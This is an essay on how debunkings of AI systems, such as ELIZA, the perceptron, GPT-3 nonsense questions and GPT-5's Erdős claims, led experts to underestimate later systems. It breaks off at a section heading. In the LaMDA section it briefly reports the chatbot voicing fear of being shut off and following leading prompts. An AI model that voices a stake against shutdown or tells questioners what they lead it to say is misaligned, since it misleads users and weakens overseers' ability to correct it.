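# When Past AI Debunkings Led Experts to Underestimate Later Systems

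## What a debunking shows, and how it can mislead later

In artificial intelligence (AI), a debunking is a demonstration that a system lacks an ability claimed for it, or that the evidence offered does not show the ability. Debunkings are nearly as old as the field. Experts have shown that a chatbot that seemed to listen was only rewording its users' sentences, and that programs that seemed to understand a passage were relying on accidental clues in the questions. The field needed this work, and much of it has held up. Occasionally, though, a debunking has led to a blind spot, in which an expert applied its lesson to a later system that it did not fit and underestimated that system.

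Two events in mathematics, seven months apart, illustrate the difficulty. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 is a language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of a text, which can then answer questions, write or reason. The problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in his papers and letters, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

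On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had posed the problem in 1946. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, published a checked and simplified version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Bloom had put the problem on a top-ten list in April. He wrote that he had expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

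Bloom was right in October, and Weil's post was still wrong after the May result. But a reader who concluded from the correction that AI systems can only look up solutions would have been wrong before the next summer. What did the correction give that reader reason to believe?

### Four claims that a debunking can support

People take a debunking to support any of four claims:

1. This evidence does not show the ability.
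2. This system lacks the ability.
3. Evidence of this kind never shows the ability.
4. Systems of this kind cannot have the ability.

Bloom's correction established that the evidence was bad, because ten solutions already in print cannot show that GPT-5 solves unsolved problems. To show that GPT-5 could not have solved one, somebody would have had to give it problems with no solution in print and a fair chance to solve them, and then watch it fail. Anyone who claims that reports of this kind never show mathematical ability has to explain why no check could make them credible, and a thorough search of the literature looks like a check that could. The claim that language models cannot do original mathematics needs an argument about how they work, which a list of ten references does not provide.

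So each claim needs its own argument. The claims also don't form a strict sequence, since a person can hold that conversation never proves understanding and still leave open whether some machine understands. Most blind spots arise when a reader accepts the next claim on the list without the argument it needs.

People can easily mistake bad evidence for a missing ability, because a failed test looks like proof of inability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, explain this mistake using cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and fail. They argue that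 researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost exclusively to good results. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people kept track of the grammar in sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

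This defence can be stretched too far. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat the average person at letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which isn't part of analogy and which the models did badly without a programming tool. They may be right, but anyone can excuse any system's failure by saying that the part it failed at isn't part of the ability being tested. As a safeguard, Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the same mechanism produces both the failure and the successes. Answering that requires experiments on the system.

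A claim about a whole kind of evidence needs a more general argument. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers one. It argues that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind the words and asking what it was trying to convey, and that they do this by reflex even when a machine produced the words. If that is correct, a fluent conversation is poor evidence of understanding, however the machine works. But the argument covers only evidence that depends on the reader's imagination, and the correctness of a proof that specialists have checked does not depend on that. Bender also holds that today's chatbots, like those of the 1960s, fundamentally only manipulate linguistic form, but this is a claim about a kind of system, and the argument about readers does not establish it.

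Sometimes a proof does rule out a whole kind of system, but readers can later mistake which kind. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. It shows that a Transformer cannot solve many problems that take a sequence of steps if it must answer in a single pass. If the same network can write out intermediate steps before it answers, each step in theory adds to what it can compute. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to Transformers that answer in a single pass, and a reader who remembered it as a proof about all Transformers would be wrong.

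### Errors in both directions

Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Erdős problems served for a while as an informal yardstick for AI, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark built from them. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark score is an inference, not a measurement, because anyone who treats it as evidence of an ability has already assumed some theory of what it means to have that ability. People who debunk a score often attack that theory, with good reason, but treating a low score as evidence that a system lacks an ability also assumes a theory.

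A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort testers use to get a system to show what it can do. In December 2025, two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, set GPT-5.2 to work on Erdős problems. The model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier than they were, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A tester who told the model that the problems were unsolved would have recorded a string of failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises against judging whether a system has a capacity from a single success or failure.

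Overclaiming is saying that a system can do more than it can, and Weil's post is an example. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, named the opposite error underclaiming, which is saying or implying that current systems can do less than they can. A typical case is a paper that reports the failures of a superseded model as failures of models in general.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. It compared the models tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing, using a capability index on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. Many of the testing dates were estimated, and among the 746 scored papers that give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Still, 52.5% of all the abstracts stated their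 conclusions about "AI" as a category, generalizing from one system to a kind of system, usually in a single sentence. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, and it warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Its figures show how much room there is for underclaiming, but not how often the conclusions were false.

Two habits of mind lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI. In the ELIZA effect, people read understanding into the output of a program that has none. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked for privacy with ELIZA, his rule-based chatbot of 1966. In the AI effect, people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple informal problems, a chorus of critics said that this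 was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler, in *CV*, dates his formula to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He meant that people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they must find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do. The usual misquotation turns his remark into a joke about the term "artificial intelligence".

Alan Turing anticipated both tendencies. In a 1948 report he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that a person who has found out the rules of its behaviour will feel little temptation to call it intelligent. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) takes this to mean that Turing expected experts to err on the side of explaining intelligence away. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025)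 treats the two effects as ends of one scale, since both measure machines against an intuitive picture of the human mind. It argues that the AI effect was relatively rare while AI was weak and spread as AI improved. McCorduck's remark, which the same article quotes, fits poorly with that history because it covers checkers programs, which were not strong AI.

Lowering one's opinion of a task after a machine does it is sometimes reasonable. People could reasonably suppose that playing chess well took general intelligence until someone built a good chess program without it. Millière and Rathkopf offer a way to tell when such a judgment is fair. A system that stores a huge table of sums cannot add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but one that has learned a general method of addition can, even if no human adds that way. They call dismissing the general method merely because it is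 unlike ours "mechanistic chauvinism."

The same person may show both the AI effect and a blind spot, but only a blind spot requires a mistake about what a system can do. For example, someone who says that chess was never a mark of intelligence may have predicted the progress of chess programs accurately.

### Why experts learned caution

Experts had learned the dangers of overclaiming over several decades. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes a cycle of springs, with bold predictions and generous funding, and winters, when both dried up. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. The first winter came in the 1970s. A second spring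 followed in the 1980s around expert systems, programs built from rules written by human specialists, and ended when the programs proved brittle in situations their rules didn't cover. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. Several carmakers later predicted that self-driving cars would arrive in 2020, and they were wrong.

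Mitchell traces the over-optimism to four fallacies, two of which bear directly on debunkings. One is the belief that a narrow success is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Another is to take names literally. A benchmark called the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" can lead to headlines about machines that understand language, when it tests only a limited version of that ability and allows shortcuts.

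These are good reasons to distrust a company's announcement of a breakthrough, but weaker reasons to be confident about what the next system will fail to do. Failure on a narrow task may be as poor a guide to general ability as success on one. When Mitchell wrote, it was also too early to judge at least one of the optimistic forecasts she quotes, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's prediction of human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Still, experts who had lived through two AI winters and read the forecasts of 1960 had some reason for suspicion, and it would be unfair to judge the sceptics of later years without considering that history.

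### How to recognise a blind spot

Experts underestimate systems for many reasons, and a past debunking is only one of them. A case counts as a blind spot when four things are true of it:

1. The earlier debunking was sound, or experts widely accepted it.
2. A later expert cited it, or visibly relied on it, in judging another system.
3. The later system differed from the earlier one in a way that mattered for the ability in question.
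4. The expert made a judgement that others could check, and it proved too low.

The later system must differ in a relevant way from the debunked one, because otherwise the debunking may still apply. For example, a new chatbot that runs on the same rules as the old one deserves the same verdict. The judgement must also be checkable, because much scepticism is not. The claim that a system "does not really understand" may be true, but no result can show that it underestimates the system unless the speaker says what a system without understanding will be unable to do.

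The events of October 2025 show how hard these conditions are to meet. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2025) presented the false claim about the Erdős problems as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson openly used a debunking to assess what was to come, but the sentence specifies no task or date, so the disproof of May 2026 cannot refute it. Bloom's expectation about the top-ten list was specific enough to check, and it was too low, but he did not base it on the October episode and he had expected progress.

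The strength of the link between a debunking and a later underestimate therefore matters, and it has three grades. The link is documented when the expert explicitly gave the debunking as a reason for the later judgement. It is plausible when the expert knew of the debunking and argued along the same lines, but did not name it as a reason or had other sufficient reasons. The two are merely coincidental when the underestimate came after the debunking and nothing else connects them. Even a documented link leaves some doubt about causes, since people sometimes cite a famous result to support an opinion they already held.

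A collection of sceptics' mistakes, chosen in hindsight, cannot show that scepticism is usually mistaken. Suppose that a hundred debunkings each led a sceptic to make a prediction, and that ninety of the predictions came true. Someone collecting striking mistakes could still fill a book with the other ten, and the book would read much the same if ninety had failed. Judging how often sceptics are wrong requires counting the predictions that held in the same way as those that failed.

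Hindsight also changes how hard an achievement looks. Bloom wrote that once he had seen the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, it seemed a natural though far from trivial extension of Erdős's own construction. Most experts had believed the conjecture true, and few had seriously tried to disprove it. Knowing the outcome makes it easy to call the earlier doubters foolish or to say that the problem was never so difficult. It is fairer to judge experts by what they could have known at the time and how much confidence they expressed. Someone who gave an event a one in ten chance may have judged well even if it happened.

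## ELIZA and the chatbots compared with it

The debunking of ELIZA is the oldest that experts still cite against chatbots, and it came from Weizenbaum, who wrote the program at MIT between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, earlier programs could produce strings of text, but ELIZA was the first designed for conversation with people. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum set out to make readers think less of the program. He wrote that once a program is explained plainly, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He added that few programs ever needed this treatment more.

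### How ELIZA works

ELIZA consists of a program that handles text and a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. The best-known script imitates a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. When the user types a sentence, the program takes four steps:

1. It scans the sentence for keywords and swaps some words as it goes, so that "you" becomes "I" and "my" becomes "your".
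2. It picks the keyword with the highest rank, a number that the script's author has assigned.
3. It tries that keyword's decomposition rules in order. Each is a template that cuts a sentence into numbered pieces if the sentence fits.
4. It takes a reassembly rule, a stock phrase with a gap for one of the pieces, fills the gap and prints the result.

When a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind. ELIZA can therefore answer "Who in particular are you thinking of", which sounds shrewd because Weizenbaum built his own insight into the ranking.

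Weizenbaum traces the reply to "You are very helpful" through the rules. The scan turns the sentence into "I are very helpful" and finds one keyword, "you". The first decomposition rule for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second is (0 I are 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It fits and cuts the sentence into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". Its first reassembly rule is "What makes you think I am 4", so ELIZA replaces the 4 with the fourth piece, without using the meaning of "helpful", and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time a sentence fits the same template, ELIZA uses the next phrase, "Does it please you to believe I am 4".

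The most impressive reply in the paper's sample conversation comes at the end. The user has been talking about a frightened father and types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made the user come there. The reader connects the father with the boyfriend, but the program is only reusing a sentence the user typed near the start, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, ELIZA also stores a copy of the sentence, reworded with one of four templates chosen at random. "Bullies" contains no keyword, and when that happens the program sometimes prints a stored sentence instead of a filler such as "Please go on".

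The largest script Weizenbaum had tried when he wrote contained about 50 keywords.

### What Weizenbaum concluded

Weizenbaum thought most of the illusion came from the user. He chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Some of ELIZA's users were very hard to convince that it was not human. Weizenbaum saw a danger in this because people were increasingly basing important decisions on what computers printed.

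Weizenbaum also proposed that drawing valid conclusions from what one hears is a better test of understanding than keeping up a conversation. ELIZA could not do that because it threw away nearly everything users typed, and he wrote that no script could remove this limit. But he described a successor that might overcome it by storing facts about the world, indicating when it had not understood, and building up a picture of the person it was talking to. If a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program would tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines, and that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. He evidently did not believe that ELIZA had exposed a limit on computers in general.

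By 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, was much gloomier. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes his alarm at how quickly ordinary people became attached to ELIZA, and at psychiatrists who hoped to automate therapy. Its central argument is that it would be morally wrong to give computers certain tasks, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, even if computers could do them. That argument gives no reason to expect that computers will be unable to do them.

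ELIZA alone is enough to prove that a program can hold a conversation that impresses people without understanding any of it, and this permanently weakens conversation as evidence of understanding. The published script also shows that ELIZA itself understood nothing, since a patient reader could use it to work out the program's replies by hand. But that doesn't settle whether a machine that produces its sentences in some other way understands them.

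The name "ELIZA effect" spread later, largely through the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He called the effect ineradicable in the 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*.

### LaMDA in June 2022

LaMDA was a Google chatbot built on a language model. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, spent months talking to it and decided that it was sentient. He said it thought and felt like a human child, according to *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022). By the time The Washington Post ran the story on 11 June 2022, Google had put Lemoine on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. It later fired him.

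Lemoine's main evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA describes a deep fear of being turned off. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator combined several chat sessions into one interview and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies. But Lemoine had told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and then asked if that was true. A Google spokeswoman quoted by the Oxford Uehiro Centre said that LaMDA "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions". Lemoine's reasons were partly religious. Michigan Public (2022) reported that he asked who he was to tell God where souls could be put.

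AI researchers rejected Lemoine's claim almost unanimously, and several mentioned ELIZA. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, told The Daily Beast, "As far as sentience goes, this is just like ELIZA all over again". Domingos limited the comparison to sentience, and nothing chatbots have done since refutes it, because a system could prove theorems without feeling anything. Lemoine's 2022 transcript is still poor evidence of feelings, for the same reason that a touching conversation with ELIZA was poor evidence in 1966.

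Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a leading critic of language models, wrote in *Nonsense on Stilts* that neither LaMDA nor similar language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, were "remotely intelligent". He placed LaMDA in a line of chatbots that included ELIZA and Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy and won a Turing test contest in 2014. He pointed out that no software from either program had survived in modern efforts to build general AI, and wrote that he was "not sure" LaMDA and similar systems would matter much to the field's future either.

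Here the comparison with ELIZA is used to predict what a kind of system will be able to do usefully. Evidence on that question came soon, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor of GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. Within months, language models were at the centre of the field.

The comparison failed because the two kinds of program improve in different ways. To make ELIZA talk about a new subject, somebody has to write new rules for it, so writing fifty keywords for psychotherapy brings a programmer no closer to a program that can translate or write code. A language model learns from text instead of following hand-written rules. About a month after the affair, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski pointed out in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022) that one model could now do tasks that had each needed a separate network. He also argued that such a model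 has to generalise, because it trains on far more text than it could memorise. Marcus described LaMDA as a very good autocomplete, which was a fair account of its training. But knowing that LaMDA predicts words is not enough to tell which questions it will get wrong, whereas somebody who knows ELIZA's rules can predict its next reply and see why it will fail.

Marcus had other grounds. He had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 himself, and he argued that language models relate words only to other words and not to the world, unlike programs such as navigation systems. He could not test LaMDA because Google had refused him access.

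Others at the time separated the question of whether LaMDA was sentient from the question of how capable it was. The computer scientist Aaronson (2022), in *Alright, so here are my comments…*, agreed that LaMDA was not sentient but called the transcript "mind-bogglingly impressive". He guessed that an expert who read it in 1990 might well have concluded that human-level AI had probably arrived by 2022, though the expert would have wanted to run some tests first. David Pfau of DeepMind did not separate the two questions. He predicted that people would one day find it incredible that anyone had thought language models "intelligent", just as we now find it incredible that people thought cameras could steal their souls (quoted in Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*).

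### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Hofstadter gave his own verdict in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist that June. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 questions with no sensible answer. It replied that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the system "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He wrote that its answers had no concepts behind them, only a huge amount of absorbed text, and that people thought otherwise because they asked it easy questions.

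That last point describes the ELIZA effect, although the article never mentions ELIZA. Hofstadter's questions were also a fairer test than Lemoine's, because Hofstadter looked for failures. But the answers could mean either that GPT-3 had no concepts or only that it answered nonsense questions as if they made sense.

Other people soon changed the prompt. A LessWrong user called rictic told GPT-3 to answer questions about real events and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* preserves the wording. With this prompt, GPT-3 could often tell real questions from nonsense. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had already used the same trick to answer an earlier critic. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* concluded that one can prove GPT-3 knows how to do something but cannot prove that it doesn't, since a slightly different prompt may get a much better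 result. Sejnowski put some of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 and told it to say "Nonsense" where appropriate, which it did for both the walk across the English Channel and the bridge in Egypt.

These retests had weaknesses too. When Sejnowski asked how tall an ant is, GPT-3 called the question nonsense because ants vary in size, and he counted this as a reasoned answer. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and Marcus's co-author, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a third option, gave some examples, and asked new questions. GPT-3 said "Yo be real" when he asked if there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It said it did not know whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. Of the questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. Davis concluded that it did better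 than chance but was unreliable, and he warned that the sample was very small.

A commenter on rictic's post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* made a stronger case for Hofstadter's view than Hofstadter had. The commenter argued that nonsense questions are rare, so anyone who meets one without warning should at first assume that it makes sense. A person who knows what a bridge is and how big Egypt is will still see that a question about moving Egypt across a bridge is absurd. A warning makes the task much easier, because a system can then rely on superficial clues, such as how seldom "Obama" and "prime number" occur together. Another commenter compared GPT-3 to a student who bluffs through an exam because the teacher seems to expect an answer, and added that within a session each bluff becomes part of the text GPT-3 has to continue, which makes another bluff more likely.

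I think both sides were partly right, and the retests do not settle how much GPT-3 understood. They do show that Hofstadter's evidence was too weak to support the claim that GPT-3 had no concepts at all.

ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of November, was a sharper test. A commenter on the same post reported that it handled the questions without any special prompt. Hofstadter had supposed that a system might learn to recognise absurd inputs if it combined language with sight, hearing and physical action, but ChatGPT did so with text alone. It still often made things up, as another commenter noted, so it had no general ability to detect gaps in its knowledge. Hofstadter's only estimate of timing was that consciousness was at least decades away, which he asked readers not to hold him to, and ChatGPT's answers do not test that estimate.

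### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had underestimated machines before, for reasons unconnected with ELIZA. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He relied on Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, who argued that programs could not match the best players without those players' ability to recognise patterns. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. A music program called EMI disturbed Hofstadter more. He had a pianist play a mazurka by EMI and one by Chopin at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the faculty thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

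Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* describes a meeting at Google in May 2014 where Douglas Hofstadter, her former doctoral adviser, told about twenty engineers that he was "terrified". He feared that creativity might turn out to be easy to mechanise, and that machines might overtake people within his children's lifetimes. The engineers were baffled. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google executive who had organised the meeting, wrote in 2022 that he felt the ground shift under his feet when he talked to LaMDA.

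Hofstadter had been privately afraid of AI for at least eight years when he ridiculed GPT-3 in public. A person can find today's system hollow and still dread its successors. Even in the Economist article, he begins by calling recent achievements astonishing and admits that he had never expected or wished to see them.

In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, he went much further. He said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 felt as if there was something there that merited the word "I", and that such systems might very soon be far more intelligent than people, though they still made many mistakes. He described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. He traced those beliefs to the computers he had known around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. Because those machines were so rigid, he had expected human-like thought to take hundreds of years. He was also surprised that deep thinking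 could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he attributed his surprise to naivety.

That same year, a reader sent Hofstadter an essay that a chatbot had written in his voice, and he replied in print that he found models such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity". *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes the passage, in which he also complains that these models are flooding the world with fakery. He was objecting to what the models do to people, and his objection would carry less weight if they wrote badly.

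### The ELIZA effect today

The ELIZA effect is still real. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024) and found that most were willing to grant such models some possibility of conscious experience. Answers varied with how often people used the models. The survey cannot show that these people were wrong, but probably few of them had better evidence than a conversation. Hofstadter has received many emails from people who are sure they have seen signs of consciousness in a chatbot, according to Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious*.

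A better chatbot should, if anything, strengthen the illusion of understanding. Sejnowski suggested that a language model acts as a mirror, so Lemoine's leading questions drew talk of sentience and Hofstadter's absurd questions drew absurd answers. He proposed testing this by having people rate the intelligence of interviewers and of the models' replies, to see whether the ratings rise together. His three interviews are far too few to establish that models mirror their interviewers. If he is right, Weizenbaum's warning also applies to sceptics, who can mistake the effect of a prompt for a fact about the machine.

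Domingos's remark is not a blind spot by the test in the opening section, because it concerns sentience and no result has shown that it underestimated the system. Hofstadter's verdict on GPT-3 was too sweeping, and a text-only successor soon did what he had thought might require sight and action. But a link between his verdict and ELIZA is at most plausible. He knew the ELIZA effect better than almost anyone and argued along the same lines, but he did not cite it, and he later gave the rigidity of early computers as his explanation.

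Marcus's article is the only documented link between ELIZA and an expert's underestimation of later systems. He cited ELIZA by name and inferred that LaMDA's relatives might not matter much, because ELIZA had no descendants. He was wrong, and those systems differed from ELIZA in exactly the relevant way. The blind spot was mild, since he wrote that he was "not sure" and made no firm prediction. ELIZA probably did not cause it, because he already believed that language models had no grasp of the world.

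## The perceptron and the doubt about neural networks

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. It was an early neural network, a set of simple units that pass signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Anyone could debunk ELIZA by reading its script, but the perceptron learned from examples and had no script, so showing what it could not do took mathematics. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of its limits in 1969. The proofs are still correct, but for years many researchers remembered them as applying to every kind of neural network.

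### How the perceptron works

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the Mark I, the machine that Rosenblatt's group built. It had 400 light sensors arranged in a square, which the group called the retina. Wires ran from the sensors, largely at random, to 512 association units, which each fired when they received enough signal. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections into the response units could change. Each had a weight, a number that a small motor set by turning an electrical dial. Because such a network has only one layer of adjustable weights, researchers call it a single-layer perceptron.

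A response unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ, each either 0 or 1, the weights are w₁ to wₙ and the threshold is θ, then:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and output = 0 otherwise.

During training, somebody shows the machine a picture and compares its output with the right answer. If a unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the weights on its active inputs go up by a small fixed amount. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, they go down. Rosenblatt proved that if there are weights that classify every example correctly, this procedure finds such weights in a finite number of steps, but for some tasks none exist.

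### The claims of 1958

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the project and announced it to the press in Washington in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the more modest demonstration, a simulated perceptron judged whether a square was on the left or the right of its field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. It could not have told squares from triangles scattered in the same way, because it grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina, not by their shape.

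Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. He told them that future perceptrons would recognise people and, after one more difficult step, translate speech. Neural networks with many layers now do both, but Rosenblatt had no evidence in 1958 that his machine was close to doing either. He was more careful in his technical work. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, and he thought separating a figure from its background was among the most baffling.

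### Four cases that defeat a single layer

The simplest task that a single-layer perceptron cannot do is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each combination of inputs places a condition on the weights and the threshold:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
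| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding w₁ ≥ θ to w₂ ≥ θ gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. But when both inputs are 1, the task requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than θ. No choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions, so training cannot find one.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5. If neither input is on, the output unit's sum is 0 and it stays off. If one is on, the sum is 1 and it fires. If both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off.

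Specialists knew that single-layer networks were limited years before Minsky and Papert's book. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. Those networks were hard to train because Rosenblatt's rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right one, and nobody could say what the right output of a hidden unit was.

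### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had been at school with Rosenblatt, and their arguments at conferences drew spectators. From about 1963 Minsky worked at MIT with Papert, a mathematician, on a general account of what perceptrons could and could not do. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) treats each association unit as a test applied to part of a picture. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of retina points that any one of these tests examines. A low order matters because a perceptron is supposed to reach its answer by adding up many small pieces of local evidence, and a unit that has to examine the whole picture is instead solving the problem itself.

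Minsky and Papert proved that the order of two tasks (the number of points a single unit must be able to examine) rises as the retina grows. One task is parity, deciding whether the number of black points is odd or even. It requires a unit that examines every point on the retina, and with only two points it is the same problem as XOR. The other is connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, it requires units that examine many hundreds of points.

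A simpler proof, for perceptrons whose units each examine only a small patch, repeats the XOR argument in pictures. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that altering either end alone joins the pieces but altering both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. To judge correctly whether the figure is connected, the perceptron must compute a sum that starts below the threshold and rises above it when either end changes. No unit's patch covers both ends, so when both change, the sum rises by both amounts and ends up higher still. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

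The book was not entirely hostile to perceptrons. It showed, for example, that a perceptron of order three can recognise whether a figure is convex. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and hardly anyone could tell which was which by looking. Block's argument was a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it did not refute the theorems.

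Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with several adjustable layers. They saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and they called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The judgement was wrong, but that description is harsh, since Minsky and Papert presented it as a guess and invited others to refute it. The guess was also understandable in 1969, because several capable groups had tried to train such networks and failed.

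### How a theorem became a verdict

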